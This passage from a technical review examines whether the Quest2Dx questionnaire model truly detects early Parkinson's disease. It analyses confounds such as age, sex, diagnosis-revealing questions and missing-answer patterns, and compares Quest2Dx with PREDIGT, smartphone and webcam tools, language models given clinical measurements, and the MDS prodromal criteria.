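A non-motor symptom isn't necessarily an early one. Constipation and poor sleep can keep getting worse for years after the diagnosis. Levodopa can cause nausea, and dopamine agonists, another group of Parkinson's drugs, can cause sudden sleepiness and compulsive gambling. A person may feel low because of changes in the brain or because of the diagnosis itself. Movement problems also affect answers to questions that don't mention movement. Someone may have stopped playing the piano because their fingers are stiff, and may no longer enjoy eating out because they spill their soup.

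Knowing the diagnosis also changes people's answers. A patient who would once have ticked "no problem" for smell may notice the loss only after a neurologist asks about it. Many patients take up exercise because their doctors recommend it, so a lifestyle survey could make vigorous exercise look like a sign of PD.

According to the conference abstract, motor questions were removed for PPMI Online. The preprint's abstract doesn't mention this step. The omission matters because Fox Insight's regular questionnaires include Part II of the MDS-UPDRS, a standard scale that measures how movement problems affect everyday tasks such as dressing and eating.

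Results by time since diagnosis would help to settle how much established disease contributes, but neither the conference abstract nor the preprint's abstract breaks down the scores by duration, age or sex. The overall AUROC of 0.977 does limit how low the AUROC for any group of patients could be, because it is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size, as long as the comparison group stays the same. If 15% of the patients had been diagnosed within the past year, the AUROC for those patients would have to be at least (0.977 − 0.85) ÷ 0.15, or about 0.85, even if the model were perfect for all the others.

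So if recent patients made up that much of the sample, the model must work fairly well for them. If they made up only 5%, the same calculation would give a minimum of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Researchers can test Quest2Dx on recent patients directly, because the diagnosis dates exist. *Fox Insight: Most Bothersome Symptoms in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease* used only answers from people within two years of diagnosis. But recent patients also know that they have PD, and this kind of calculation can't put a limit on the model's performance for people without a diagnosis.

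Diagnostic errors give another clue about what the model detects. If 10% of the people who report PD actually had something else and answered the questions as people without PD do, the model would rank them above people without PD only half the time. Its AUROC could then be at most 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.95. Quest2Dx scored 0.977, even though autopsy studies have often found error rates of 10% or more.

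If the error rate in PPMI Online is similar, many of the misdiagnosed people must answer like patients with PD. Some have a disease with similar symptoms. All of them also live with a PD diagnosis, and many take the same drugs as patients with PD. The score therefore probably reflects both the disease and the experience of being a patient.

### Age and sex

PD becomes more common with age, and so do constipation, poor sleep and hearing loss. If the people without PD in a survey are younger than the patients, a model can score well by identifying older people. It can do this even without a question about age, because retirement, cataracts and a long list of medicines are all signs of older age.

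The size of the effect depends on the age gap. If ages in both groups follow a bell curve, the AUROC of a model that uses only age is:

AUROC = Φ(difference in average age ÷ √(SD₁² + SD₂²))

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of age in the two groups, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The patients' ages in *Lifestyle factors and clinical severity of Parkinson’s disease* had a standard deviation of 10.2 years. If the people without PD were ten years younger on average, with the same spread, the formula would give Φ(10 ÷ 14.4), or about 0.76, for a model that used only age.

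Age can't fully explain Quest2Dx's results, though. For age alone to produce a result of 0.977, the groups would have to differ in age by almost 29 years. Adding more age-related questions wouldn't change this, because answers linked to PD only through age can't reveal more about who has PD than date of birth does.

Age would also add less to a model that already separates the groups well. In the example with a ten-year gap, if the symptoms provide evidence independent of age, adding age to a model based on symptoms alone would raise its AUROC from 0.969 to 0.977. This small gain amounts to 8 more correctly ranked pairs out of every 1,000 and could decide which of two models ranks higher.

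Sex can also help distinguish the two groups, because PD is more common in men and patients' wives are likely to volunteer for the group without PD. If men made up 60% of the patients and 30% of the people without PD, sex alone would give an AUROC of 0.65.

Some use of age and sex is legitimate, because an older man has a higher risk of Parkinson's than a younger woman and a doctor should take that into account. But age separates people less well in a clinic that screens only those over 60, because their ages vary less than the survey volunteers' ages. Researchers can measure how much the AUROC depends on age and sex by comparing each patient with a person of the same age and sex without the disease, or by calculating a separate AUROC for each age band. If the AUROC hardly changes, age and sex contributed little to it.

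### Questions that give the diagnosis away

Some questions reveal the diagnosis without asking about symptoms. Tanner and Marek list Parkinson's status, medication and surgery among the subjects of PPMI Online's medical history section. People who take levodopa or have electrodes implanted in the brain to control tremor almost certainly have PD or a similar condition. If 90% of patients and 1% of other people reported taking levodopa, that question alone would give an AUROC of about 0.945.

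Researchers would exclude an obvious question like that one, but others are easier to overlook. One PPMI form on movement asks about small handwriting, a soft voice and shuffling steps, and its last question is whether anyone has ever told the person that they have PD. Removing the whole form would remove that question too, but a researcher who deletes only the questions that describe motor decline might leave it in.

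Some answers can also suggest that a volunteer doesn't have PD. PPMI Online may ask about caregiving, and someone who looks after a partner with PD most likely doesn't have it. A question about family history could have the same effect, since healthy people often join because a parent has PD. A model trained on a survey with many patients' children could learn that a family history lowers the risk of PD, although it raises the risk in the general population.

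The cross-questionnaire test won't reliably expose questions that give away the diagnosis. If both surveys ask about medication, BERT will treat the two questions as similar, and the model will use the same clue in both surveys. The group's ranking of questions is a better safeguard, because such a question would normally rank near the top, where anyone who knows the disease would spot it. The preprint's abstract doesn't name the top questions, so it doesn't show whether they cover loss of smell and constipation or something less useful to a doctor.

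### Gaps that carry information

The missing-answer token lets Quest2Dx use a skipped question as a clue. Suppose that 30% of patients and 10% of other people leave a certain question blank, perhaps because it comes late in the survey and the patients are tired. A blank would then triple the odds of PD. A model has less chance to learn this if each blank is filled with the most common answer, so the token's advantage over filling in blanks could come partly from these clues.

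Those clues might be worthless or misleading in an ordinary clinic. A patient may leave a question blank because the receptionist called her name, and a man who would have given up on the questionnaire on a computer may finish it because a nurse reads him the questions.

Answers are also missing from the two surveys for different reasons. In PPMI Online, participants can skip any question. In Fox Insight, as Smolensky and colleagues explain, participants can't leave a question blank once they open a questionnaire, but they can choose "Prefer Not to Answer". They also have to finish one questionnaire before they can start the next. A blank in Fox Insight therefore usually means that the person never reached or never received the questionnaire.

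Fox Insight gives one set of questionnaires to people who report PD and a different set to everyone else. If researchers put all the answers into one table, each group would have blanks in the columns for the other group's questionnaires. A model with a missing-answer token could then identify the patients from the blanks alone.

The remedy is to use only the questions that both groups receive. Fox Insight's documentation clearly describes the split, so anyone preparing the data would have good reason to do this, and nothing in the preprint's abstract suggests that the researchers failed to. The documentation for PPMI Online is even more reassuring. Tanner and Marek describe a single platform for people with and without PD and mention no rule that assigns questionnaires by diagnosis, though they allow for extra surveys, including some about care partners' experience.

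Removing questions that more than half of the respondents left blank would not necessarily have removed those that only patients received. People without PD made up about 31% of the PPMI Online sample, so a patient-only question could have stayed in if at least 72% of the patients answered it. Questions that only people without PD received would always have been removed, because at least 69% of the sample would have left them blank.

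The experiment with the 20% limit on blank answers suggests that at most 26 of the 131 questions were for patients only. The limit seems to apply to each respondent, since it left fewer samples, according to the abstract. A person could therefore leave at most 26 questions blank and stay in the data. If more than 26 had been for patients only, everyone without PD would have been excluded, leaving no comparison group.

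The model's AUROC of 0.977 also makes a large leak of this kind unlikely. If a whole questionnaire had gone only to patients, nearly every patient would have answered at least part of it and nobody else could have, so the AUROC would have been very close to 1. A few unanswered questions could still have revealed who was a patient.

Researchers with access to the data could measure what remains by training a model only on which questions each person answered, not on the answers themselves. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that this pattern barely helps identify who has PD. If the AUROC were 0.8 or 0.9, much of Quest2Dx's score could come from which questions people answered, and the researchers would have to test Quest2Dx again on questions that everyone had answered.

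## Tests checked against a clinician's diagnosis

In a clinical study, unlike in PPMI Online or Fox Insight, a neurologist examines the participants. The neurologist can exclude people whose tremor comes from a drug or another disease, and can check the comparison group for undiagnosed PD. The researchers also know how long each patient has had symptoms and whether they take levodopa. A remaining problem is that most patients in these studies know their diagnosis when they fill in the questionnaire.

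### How often the clinical diagnosis is right

Researchers can use brain tissue donated after death to check the diagnosis a patient had in life. In *Validating the Accuracy of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Diagnosis*, di Biase, Pecoraro and Di Lazzaro (2025) reviewed the records of 1,048 brain donors in the United Kingdom whose doctors had diagnosed PD. Autopsy confirmed the diagnosis in 852 of them, or 81%. Of the other 196, about a fifth had only dementia with Lewy bodies, a closely related disease in which dementia appears early. Others had multiple system atrophy, Alzheimer's disease or damage from poor blood supply, and nearly half had more than one disease.

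Early diagnoses were less accurate. Among 81 donors whose doctors had diagnosed PD within three years of the first symptoms, autopsy confirmed only 57%. This figure needs caution because these donors may have been unusual. Doctors often diagnose PD within three years, yet only 81 of the 1,048 donors were diagnosed that early.

Clinicians' diagnoses matched autopsy findings more often in a larger international collection. In *Pathology and Genetics in a Global Cohort of Parkinsonian Disorders*, Wu, du Toit and colleagues (2026) found that Lewy bodies, the clumps of alpha-synuclein typical of PD, were the main abnormality in 90.4% of 1,171 people with a clinical diagnosis of PD. But they treated PD and dementia with Lewy bodies as one disease at autopsy, whereas di Biase and colleagues counted confusing the two as an error. Counting the 38 or so donors who had only dementia with Lewy bodies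 as correct would raise the British figure from 81% to 85%, so this difference in definition explains less than half of the gap.

Doctors diagnose more accurately when they can review the whole course of an illness. *Neuropathological correlates of parkinsonian disorders in a large Dutch autopsy series* (2020) reports an accuracy of 89.3% for newer diagnostic criteria applied to patients' complete records, compared with 80.6% in an earlier analysis that pooled several autopsy studies. A researcher testing a screening tool usually has only a diagnosis from the first years of illness to check it against.

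The comparison group contains errors too. Wu and colleagues found that Lewy bodies were the main abnormality in 33 of 745 donors whom doctors had considered neurologically normal. Some of those 33 might have developed PD if they had lived longer.

A model that agreed with neurologists about every patient would therefore still be wrong about perhaps 10 to 20 of every 100 people it flagged. An ordinary test against clinical diagnoses can't reveal these errors, because the model makes the same ones as the neurologists. When the model is right and the neurologist is wrong, the test counts the disagreement as the model's mistake.

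One remedy is to wait for a later diagnosis. *Early assessment, diagnosis and treatment of Parkinsonism and Related Syndromes study (ExPRESS)*, a 2026 protocol, describes a study of people who recently developed parkinsonism. The researchers will try to use information collected at the start to predict each person's diagnosis four years later, or the autopsy result if there is one. Another is to train on autopsy results. At the Mayo Clinic, Dickson and his colleagues used versions of GPT-4 to extract symptoms and their dates from brain donors' medical records. They then trained six models to predict the autopsy finding from 197 clinical features and the time each one appeared.

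### PREDIGT in newly diagnosed patients

PREDIGT, a risk score developed in Ottawa, had the closest thing to a clinical test of a Parkinson's questionnaire before Quest2Dx. It combines five kinds of risk in one formula:

score = (E + D + I) × G × T

E stands for environmental exposures, D for inherited DNA variants, I for changes in the body from the interaction of genes and environment, G for sex, and T for age. Where the cause is unknown, the score uses a substitute, such as constipation for an exposure in the gut or family history for inherited risk. Because the formula multiplies by age and sex, the same symptoms give an older man a higher score than a younger woman.

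The Ottawa group took PREDIGT's weights from 75 published meta-analyses and didn't adjust them to the people in the test. Quest2Dx learns its weights from survey respondents, so it can find patterns that nobody has published, but also patterns that exist only in that survey. In PPMI's clinic study, for example, a larger share of patients than of healthy people had smoked, although most research links smoking with a lower risk of PD. This would have lowered PREDIGT's accuracy because its weights were fixed, while a model trained on those people could have gained accuracy by treating smoking as a warning sign.

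Li, Mestre and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the PREDIGT score’s performance in identifying newly diagnosed Parkinson’s patients*, tested the score on two groups:

- **DeNoPa**, a study at a single German centre, supplied 135 patients who had not yet taken levodopa and 110 healthy people of similar age and sex.
- **PPMI's clinic study**, which is separate from PPMI Online, supplied patients from 33 centres. They had received their diagnosis within the past two years and were still untreated, and a brain scan had confirmed that they were losing dopamine nerve endings. The questionnaire test used 141 of these patients and 75 healthy people, because only they had also answered questions about environmental exposures.

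The questionnaire alone reached an AUROC of 0.81 in DeNoPa and 0.64 in PPMI. An AUROC of 0.64 means that in more than a third of random pairings of a patient with a healthy person, the healthy person gets the higher score. The researchers attribute much of the gap between the two studies to PPMI not having asked people about their sense of smell when they joined. When they applied the PPMI version of the questionnaire to the DeNoPa participants, its AUROC was 0.72, so both the questions and the participants contributed to the gap.

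The researchers then added a smell test as a second step for people whose questionnaire score was above a threshold. In DeNoPa, where participants sniffed scented pens, this raised the AUROC to 0.90, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 94%. In PPMI, where participants scratched and sniffed 40 printed scents, it raised the AUROC to 0.89.

The smell test accounts for most of the two-step screen's performance. At the best threshold in DeNoPa, 96% of patients went on to the second step, but so did 64% of healthy people, so the questionnaire spared only about one healthy person in three from further testing. In PPMI, the best result came from giving everyone the smell test, which means the questionnaire screened out no one. By contrast, measuring total alpha-synuclein in spinal fluid added nothing to the DeNoPa questionnaire, because patients and healthy people had similar levels.

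These results are lower than those of Quest2Dx partly because the test was harder. The patients had early disease and took no Parkinson's drugs, so drug side effects couldn't help identify them. The groups also had similar ages and proportions of men, so age and sex were of little help in telling them apart. But PREDIGT's questionnaire also covered only 12 or 13 risk factors and took its weights from the literature, while Quest2Dx used 131 questions and was trained on data from tens of thousands of people. Nobody can tell from the two sets of results how much of the gap comes from a better model and how much from participants who were easier to classify.

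Li and colleagues also had an easier task than a doctor would in one respect, because they excluded 24 people in DeNoPa whom doctors had originally classified as having PD but later diagnosed differently. These people made up about 15% of the original patient group. Excluding them made the labels more accurate, but their symptoms were probably the hardest to interpret, and a clinic can't know in advance whom to leave out.

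### A shorter form with questions about movement

The Ottawa group later revised both steps in a pilot study, *PREDIGT 2.0* (Li, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). They dropped the less useful questions about environmental exposures, added questions about fatigue, handwriting and slowness, and replaced the 40-scent kit with a card of eight scents. They recruited 305 people at two outpatient neurology clinics in 2023 and 2024, and 163 completed every part: 49 with PD or dementia with Lewy bodies, 93 healthy people and 21 with other neurological diseases.

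The new 11-item questionnaire reached an AUROC of 0.96 against healthy people, compared with 0.76 for the old one. The same participants provided the data for both versions, so the improvement must come from the questions and their scoring. Two of the three new questions are about small handwriting and slowness, which are movement signs that doctors already use to recognise PD. Adding them makes sense if the aim is to find people who have the disease but have not yet seen a neurologist. They would help less in the prodromal stage, before these signs are clear.

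Adding the smell card raised the AUROC only from 0.96 to 0.97. The card alone scored 0.94, about the same as the full kit's 0.93, which is encouraging for home testing. But nearly half of the 305 participants didn't complete everything, and they may differ from those who did. Quest2Dx's missing-answer token handles individual skipped questions, but the model can't score people who never return the form.

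An 11-item form thus came close to Quest2Dx's score of 0.977 with less than a tenth of the questions, probably because a few direct questions about movement provide as much information about established PD as many indirect ones about sleep, mood and daily life. This makes Quest2Dx's avoidance of motor questions more interesting for early detection, but its high score for distinguishing people with PD from healthy people is less remarkable than it looks.

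### Similar diseases

PREDIGT 2.0 did much worse when the comparison group had other neurological diseases, with its AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.81. That group had only 21 people, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.68 to 0.94).

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in the German city of Münster recruited 276 people with PD at various stages, 124 with other movement disorders and 89 healthy people for a larger study. Neurologists confirmed every diagnosis, and a senior specialist reviewed each one. The participants used a smartphone to answer 30 yes-or-no questions about non-motor symptoms. Brenner, Plagwitz and colleagues analysed the answers in *Utilizing a Non-Motor Symptoms Questionnaire and Machine Learning to Differentiate Movement Disorders* (2022).

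Healthy people answered "yes" to 2.4 questions on average, people with PD to 9.9, and people with other movement disorders to 7.4. Anyone with a serious movement disorder is likely to sleep badly, feel low or have trouble concentrating, so the number of "yes" answers is a better guide to whether someone is ill than to which disease they have.

The best model separated people with PD from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 88.7%. Counting the "yes" answers gave 84.9%, so machine learning added less than four percentage points. The count was less accurate at separating PD from the other movement disorders, at 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The best model for this task reached 72.1% after the researchers added age, height, weight, family history and the effect of alcohol on tremor. It correctly classified 83% of the people with PD but also labelled about 38% of those with other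 diseases as having PD.

This harder comparison is closer to the problem doctors face. People come to a neurologist with a shaking hand or a slow walk, and the neurologist has to choose among several explanations, rarely just between PD and good health. *Novel applications of machine learning and computational neuroscience models to neuroimaging*, a 2026 review, likewise calls the comparison with healthy people less relevant in practice for brain scans.

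Specialists also find this difficult. Cummings (2025) used a single sensor on the lower back to distinguish 260 people with PD from 18 with other forms of parkinsonism. The best model used only recordings of people standing up from a chair, walking, turning and sitting down again. Its balanced accuracy was 78.2%, within 0.2 percentage points of that of movement disorder experts. Because the smaller group had only 18 people, classifying one of them differently would change the balanced accuracy by almost three points. Even with that uncertainty, the 72.1% from a questionnaire looks respectable in comparison.

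In screening, however, confusing PD with a similar disease is not always harmful. A family doctor who refers someone with multiple system atrophy has done the right thing, even if the form suggested PD, because that patient also needs a neurologist. The more relevant false alarms come from people with common complaints such as depression, arthritis, sleep apnoea or long-standing constipation.

Neither of the comparison groups in Münster represents these patients well. The healthy volunteers in other clinical studies are also unusually healthy. PPMI required its healthy participants to have no significant neurological problem, no parent, sibling or child with PD, and a score of at least 26 out of 30 on a test of thinking and memory. Many people in a waiting room would fail at least one of these requirements even though they don't have PD.

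### Webcams and phone sensors

Recordings of behaviour avoid some of the weaknesses of a questionnaire, because knowing the diagnosis affects a person's answers more than it affects the rhythm of their tremor.

On the PARK website, people speak, make facial expressions and perform movement tasks in front of a webcam. *Remote AI Screening for Parkinson's Disease* (2025) describes data from 1,865 participants, some supervised in clinics and others alone at home. On three test sets with 389 people in total, 188 of them with PD, PARK had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87 and an accuracy of just over 80%. The abstract does not specify who made each diagnosis, so these results are only partly comparable with those from neurologist-confirmed groups. In a smaller test on 30 people, PARK was 83.7% accurate and its results agreed well with those of three movement disorder specialists, but with so few people,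 one more error would lower the accuracy by over three points.

PARK can also withhold a result when it is uncertain. For example, a tool that is right about 90% of 80 clear cases and 50% of 20 unclear ones is 82% accurate if it gives everyone a result, and 90% accurate if it withholds the 20 unclear results. Withholding them is safer for a person alone at home, provided that those 20 people can get an examination instead. Accuracy figures should then be reported with the share of people who received no result.

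The diagnoses in Win's test of CheckPD, a smartphone app, are better documented because neurologists confirmed them. The final test compared 45 people with PD and 45 healthy people, all of whom had completed every task. The best single task was holding the phone at rest while it measured tremor, with an AUROC of 0.885. Adding walking and a pinching task on the screen raised the AUROC to 0.913, but chance could easily produce a gain of that size among 90 people.

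The choice of neural network mattered more for some tasks. For tremor with the arms held out, the AUROC was 0.681 with a network that processed the signal only as a sequence and 0.875 with one that first detected short local patterns. A tremor is a short pattern that repeats several times a second, so the improvement is plausible. Because everyone in the comparison group was healthy, the test can't show whether the app would distinguish PD from essential tremor, a more common condition that also makes the hands shake. Win asks for such a test before any clinical use.

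### Language models with clinical measurements

The highest figures in this group of studies come from general-purpose language models, but those models received much stronger evidence. Shin and colleagues gave them ten measurements for each participant in PPMI's clinic study. Three were scores from the standard PD rating scale, including the neurologist's examination of movement, one was a smell-test result, and six came from dopamine scans.

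The researchers asked each model to choose between PD and healthy. On a test set of 99 people with PD and 23 healthy people, the best models got 121 of 122 right, an accuracy of 99.2%. Logistic regression, a far simpler method, got 119 right with the same ten measurements. A program that answered "PD" every time would have got 99 right, or 81%, which is why the researchers relied mainly on the F1 score:

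F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × sensitivity ÷ (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

The researchers calculated the score once for each group, treating that group as the one to find, and averaged the two values. The best language models scored 0.987 and logistic regression 0.960. The language models had a small advantage because the researchers chose each model's instructions based on its results on this same test set.

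A second test used 31 people who had joined PPMI later. Logistic regression got 28 right, the best language model without extra training got 30, and GPT-4o-mini, after training on PPMI examples, got all 31. A support vector machine that had matched logistic regression on the first test got only 15 right. Its drop shows that a high score on one group may not hold on another, although 31 people are too few to rank the other models.

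These language models all date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, but newer models would have little room to improve on 121 out of 122. The more serious limitation is circularity. PPMI used the movement examination and the dopamine scan to decide who had PD, so a model that receives both largely repeats that decision. Quest2Dx receives neither and uses questionnaire answers, which cost much less to collect and are much less directly connected to the diagnosis.

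One small language model classified the same patient as healthy in 13 of 30 runs and as having PD in the other 17. The researchers checked the most inconsistent cases and found no borderline measurements, so the uncertainty came from the models rather than the patients' measurements. A clinic would need to know how often answers change between runs before relying on a single one. Everyone in the two test sets had complete data, so the study did not test the effect of skipped questions.

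### Comparing the results

The table compares these results with the AUROCs that *Language Modeling Screens Parkinson’s Disease with Self-reported Questionnaires* reports for Quest2Dx. The numbers of people are the sizes of the groups in each test, where the source gives them.

| Test | People with PD | Comparison group | Source of diagnosis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest2Dx, same survey | Volunteers, mostly with established PD | Volunteers without a diagnosis | Respondents | AUROC 0.974–0.977 |
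| Quest2Dx, different survey | As above | As above | Respondents | AUROC 0.920–0.952 |
| PREDIGT questionnaire, DeNoPa | 135, new and untreated | 110 healthy | Clinicians, with follow-up | AUROC 0.81 |
| PREDIGT questionnaire, PPMI | 141, new and untreated | 75 healthy | Clinicians and brain scan | AUROC 0.64 |
| PREDIGT with smell test | As in the two rows above | As in the two rows above | As in the two rows above | AUROC 0.90 (DeNoPa), 0.89 (PPMI) |
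| PREDIGT 2.0 with smell card | 49, including dementia with Lewy bodies | 93 healthy | Neurology clinics | AUROC 0.97 |
| PREDIGT 2.0 with smell card | The same 49 | 21 with other neurological diseases | Neurology clinics | AUROC 0.81 |
| Münster questionnaire | 276, various stages | 89 healthy | Neurologists | Balanced accuracy 88.7% |
| Münster questionnaire | The same 276 | 124 with other movement disorders | Neurologists | Balanced accuracy 72.1% |
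| PARK | 188 | 201 without PD | Not specified in the abstract | AUROC 0.85–0.87 |
| CheckPD | 45 | 45 healthy | Neurologists | AUROC 0.913 |
| Language models | 99 | 23 healthy | PPMI clinicians | Accuracy 99.2% |

Some of the figures use different measures, but a rough conversion is possible. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width and the model uses the best threshold, then:

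AUROC = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(balanced accuracy))

Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, turning a share of the bell curve back into a position on it. By this formula, the Münster questionnaire would have an AUROC of about 0.96 against healthy people and 0.80 against other movement disorders. These values are close to PREDIGT 2.0's 0.97 and 0.81, although the two groups worked in different countries and used different questions. The agreement suggests that questionnaires in general perform worse against other movement disorders than against healthy people, and Quest2Dx probably would too.

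The choice of comparison group can therefore change the result more than the choice of model. PREDIGT 2.0, for example, scores 0.97 when everyone without PD is healthy, but with the same questions it would score 0.89 if half of that group had other neurological diseases instead (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.81).

Disease stage has a similar effect, but the table can't isolate it because the lowest scores come from new, untreated patients, who also answered the questionnaires with the fewest useful questions. The source of the diagnosis also affects the AUROC. Random diagnostic errors lower it, while a diagnosis based on the same evidence as the model's input raises it, as with the language models.

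Ranking the tests fairly requires giving them to the same people, as the Ottawa group did with the two versions of PREDIGT. Researchers could give patients both the Quest2Dx questionnaire and the 11-item PREDIGT form at their first neurology appointment, before they receive a diagnosis, and compare both scores with the diagnosis several years later.

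## Studies that follow people before diagnosis

To show that a test detects PD early, researchers have to score people without a diagnosis and wait to see who develops the disease. The participants don't know whether they will develop it, so Parkinson's drugs and conversations with a neurologist can't influence their answers.

Such studies need many participants because few people develop PD in any one year. A guideline from the German Society of Neurology, *Definition and diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease*, describes a study in the general population that used the MDS criteria for prodromal PD, the stage before movement signs allow a diagnosis. Over three years, the criteria had a sensitivity of 66.7%, a specificity of 98.8% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 40%. Rearranging the formula for PPV gives the share of participants who developed PD:

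share = PPV × (1 − specificity) ÷ (PPV × (1 − specificity) + sensitivity × (1 − PPV))

The result is about 1.2% in three years, or 0.4% a year. At that rate, about 200 of 10,000 similar adults would develop PD in five years. Even this estimate may be too high, because researchers who examine everyone find cases that family doctors miss. Medical records usually show 1 to 2 new cases a year per 1,000 people over 65, or 50 to 100 per 10,000 in five years.

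Only the few people who develop Parkinson's during the study contribute to the estimate of sensitivity. If a test finds 70% of 200 new cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points in either direction. With 50 cases it is about 13 points. The number of cases counted falls further when participants move away, lose interest or die.

A five-year study may also be too short. Constipation can begin ten years before diagnosis, so if a model correctly flagged a man who received a PD diagnosis in year seven, the study would count him as a false alarm.

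Researchers need fewer participants if they recruit people already at high risk, but the results may not apply to patients in an ordinary clinic. They can also avoid waiting for diagnoses by scoring answers that people gave years ago and checking who has PD now.

### How the MDS criteria combine evidence

The MDS published its research criteria in 2015 and updated them in 2019. The factor by which each risk factor, symptom or test result multiplies the odds of prodromal PD is its likelihood ratio. When a sign is present, the ratio is:

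likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

If 60% of people with prodromal PD and 15% of other people have a poor sense of smell, that result has a likelihood ratio of 4. A normal sense of smell lowers the odds of prodromal PD. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, or 0.40 ÷ 0.85, which is about 0.47. A test the person hasn't taken doesn't change the odds.

The 2019 update revised many of the ratios and added type 2 diabetes, physical inactivity, low scores on a test of thinking and memory, and low blood urate in men. A final probability of at least 80% counts as "probable" prodromal PD, and 50% to 79% as "possible".

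*Tracking prodromal Parkinson's disease* (Kulcsarova, Christova and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-smoking patient who had been exposed to pesticides and had a poor sense of smell, constipation and movement signs too slight for a diagnosis. The updated criteria gave this patient a 53.7% probability of prodromal Parkinson's, or odds of 1.16 (0.537 ÷ 0.463).

About five years later, the patient also had urinary problems, poor results on a cognitive test, low physical activity, exposure to solvents and an abnormal dopamine scan. The probability was now 99.1%, or odds of about 110 to 1, which was about 95 times the earlier odds. The patient developed clear PD about a year later.

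The scan accounts for most of that rise, because the criteria assign an abnormal scan a likelihood ratio of about 40. The other changes together did little more than double the odds.

Questionnaire answers alone rarely raise a person's probability above 80%. Someone who starts at 2% needs a combined likelihood ratio of 196 to get there, and loss of smell and constipation together give only about 8. REM sleep behaviour disorder (acting out dreams) has a ratio of 130 if an overnight recording in a sleep laboratory confirms it, but below 3 if the only evidence is a positive questionnaire.

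In *Prodromal Parkinsonism and Neurodegenerative Risk Stratification in REM Sleep Behavior Disorder*, 73.7% of the people with the sleep disorder met the criteria for probable prodromal PD. When the researchers replaced the laboratory result with a questionnaire, only 12% did.

The researchers also applied the criteria to people diagnosed with PD a median of about seven months earlier. With simple clinical measures alone, 21.3% reached the 80% threshold, and the researchers reasoned that the patients' scores would have been no higher before diagnosis. If all the patients had also had an abnormal dopamine scan, 87% would have reached the threshold.

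The threshold is so strict that only 0.3% of the study's comparison group met it. At that specificity, even a model with Quest2Dx's AUROC of 0.977 would find only about half of the patients, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. So the low figure doesn't mean the answers contain little information.

The threshold suits the criteria's main use, choosing people for research and drug trials. *Layered classification in Parkinson’s disease* notes that the criteria do not diagnose PD in routine care before symptoms appear.

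### How well the criteria have predicted PD

In the study that the German guideline describes, sensitivity was lower and PPV was higher over five and ten years than over three. Both changes are expected in a disease that develops slowly. Some people who had seemed to be false positives later developed PD, which raised the PPV, and so did some who had shown few signs at the start, which lowered the sensitivity.

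The figures probably come from the Bruneck Study, which has followed residents of a town in northern Italy. *Application of the Updated Movement Disorder Society Criteria for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease* (Marini, Seppi and colleagues, 2021) used data from 539 participants aged 55 to 94 who had no PD in 2005. Researchers examined them again after about five and ten years. The criteria didn't exist in 2005, so the researchers later calculated the starting probabilities from the information on file.

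In a group this size, 1.2% is about six people. A sensitivity of 66.7% would then mean the criteria flagged four of the six, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

Marini and colleagues tested whether the 2019 update predicted PD better than the original criteria. The updated criteria gave higher probabilities to people who later developed PD and lower ones to those who didn't, and the number of people with a probability of at least 80% rose from 12 to 16. But the predictions were no more accurate, because few of the people who developed PD moved into a different category. Marini and colleagues think the sample was probably too small to show an improvement.

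The criteria did worse in the Slovak study by Kulcsarova and colleagues. Between 2014 and 2018, they enrolled 160 people who were having a colonoscopy in Košice and had constipation or another possible early symptom. About five years later, 87 returned. Two of them had developed PD, and a third had developed corticobasal syndrome, another brain disease that causes stiffness and slowness.

None of these three people had reached 80% at the start, although two had been above 50%. The three returning participants who had reached 80% did not develop PD during the study, and one of them had dropped below 50% by the second examination. Both people who developed PD scored above 80% at that examination, but only about a year before their diagnosis. Most participants had not had a dopamine scan or a night in a sleep laboratory at the start, so the researchers lacked the strongest evidence the criteria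 can use.

Symptoms also came and went. The share of returning participants with constipation fell from 42% to 7%, and the calculated probability fell for 48 people and rose for 37. Some of the change is due to the setting, since people having a colonoscopy often have bowel trouble at the time, and the researchers also changed some of their methods between examinations. Still, a model that scores one questionnaire could give the same person a different result a few years later for reasons unrelated to PD. Repeating the questionnaire would help separate lasting symptoms from temporary ones.

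*A retrospective study of the MDS criteria for prodromal Parkinson's disease* estimates that about one-third of PD patients have a recognisable prodromal phase. Better questions might raise that share, but some patients may have no noticeable early symptoms, and a questionnaire can't detect the disease in them at that stage.

### Studies under way

AI-PRA, a European study, will compare an AI model directly with the MDS criteria. In their protocol, Virameteekul and colleagues plan to recruit 60 people aged 50 or over in three countries and follow them for 12 months. Each must have laboratory-confirmed REM sleep behaviour disorder, a fall in blood pressure on standing that is caused by nerve damage, or a loss of smell confirmed by a smell test. The model will combine smartwatch data on movement, activity and sleep with clinical information and self-reported risk factors. No results are available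 yet.

AI-PRA will judge the predictions against dopamine scans rather than later diagnoses, because a one-year study of 60 people would probably produce too few diagnoses. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder develop PD or a related disease at a rate of about 6% a year, so even if all 60 had the disorder, only three or four would probably develop one of these diseases during the study. A scan can show a loss of dopamine nerve endings before the movement signs are clear, but it can't show when, or whether, a person will develop PD. The MDS criteria can also include a dopamine scan, so for a fair comparison they would have to be calculated without it.

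AI-PROGNOSIS, the project behind the study, has already tested a model that uses only wrist-sensor data and basic details such as age and sex. The researchers trained it on people with PD and healthy people, then applied it to at-risk people without a diagnosis. Higher scores were associated with signs of reduced dopamine function and abnormal alpha-synuclein. This is better evidence for early detection than another comparison of diagnosed and healthy people, but it links the scores to biology at a single point in time and doesn't show whether they predict later disease.

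Jay Alberts and his team at the Cleveland Clinic have developed a model that uses health records to estimate a person's risk of developing PD within two years. The Parkinson's Foundation, which is funding the work, describes the next step in *Combining AI and Skin Biopsies to Detect Parkinson's Years Earlier*. Alberts will invite people with high and low risk scores to give three tiny skin samples, and a laboratory will measure the altered alpha-synuclein in each. He expects to find more of it in the high-risk group. The foundation does not report the number of participants or any results.

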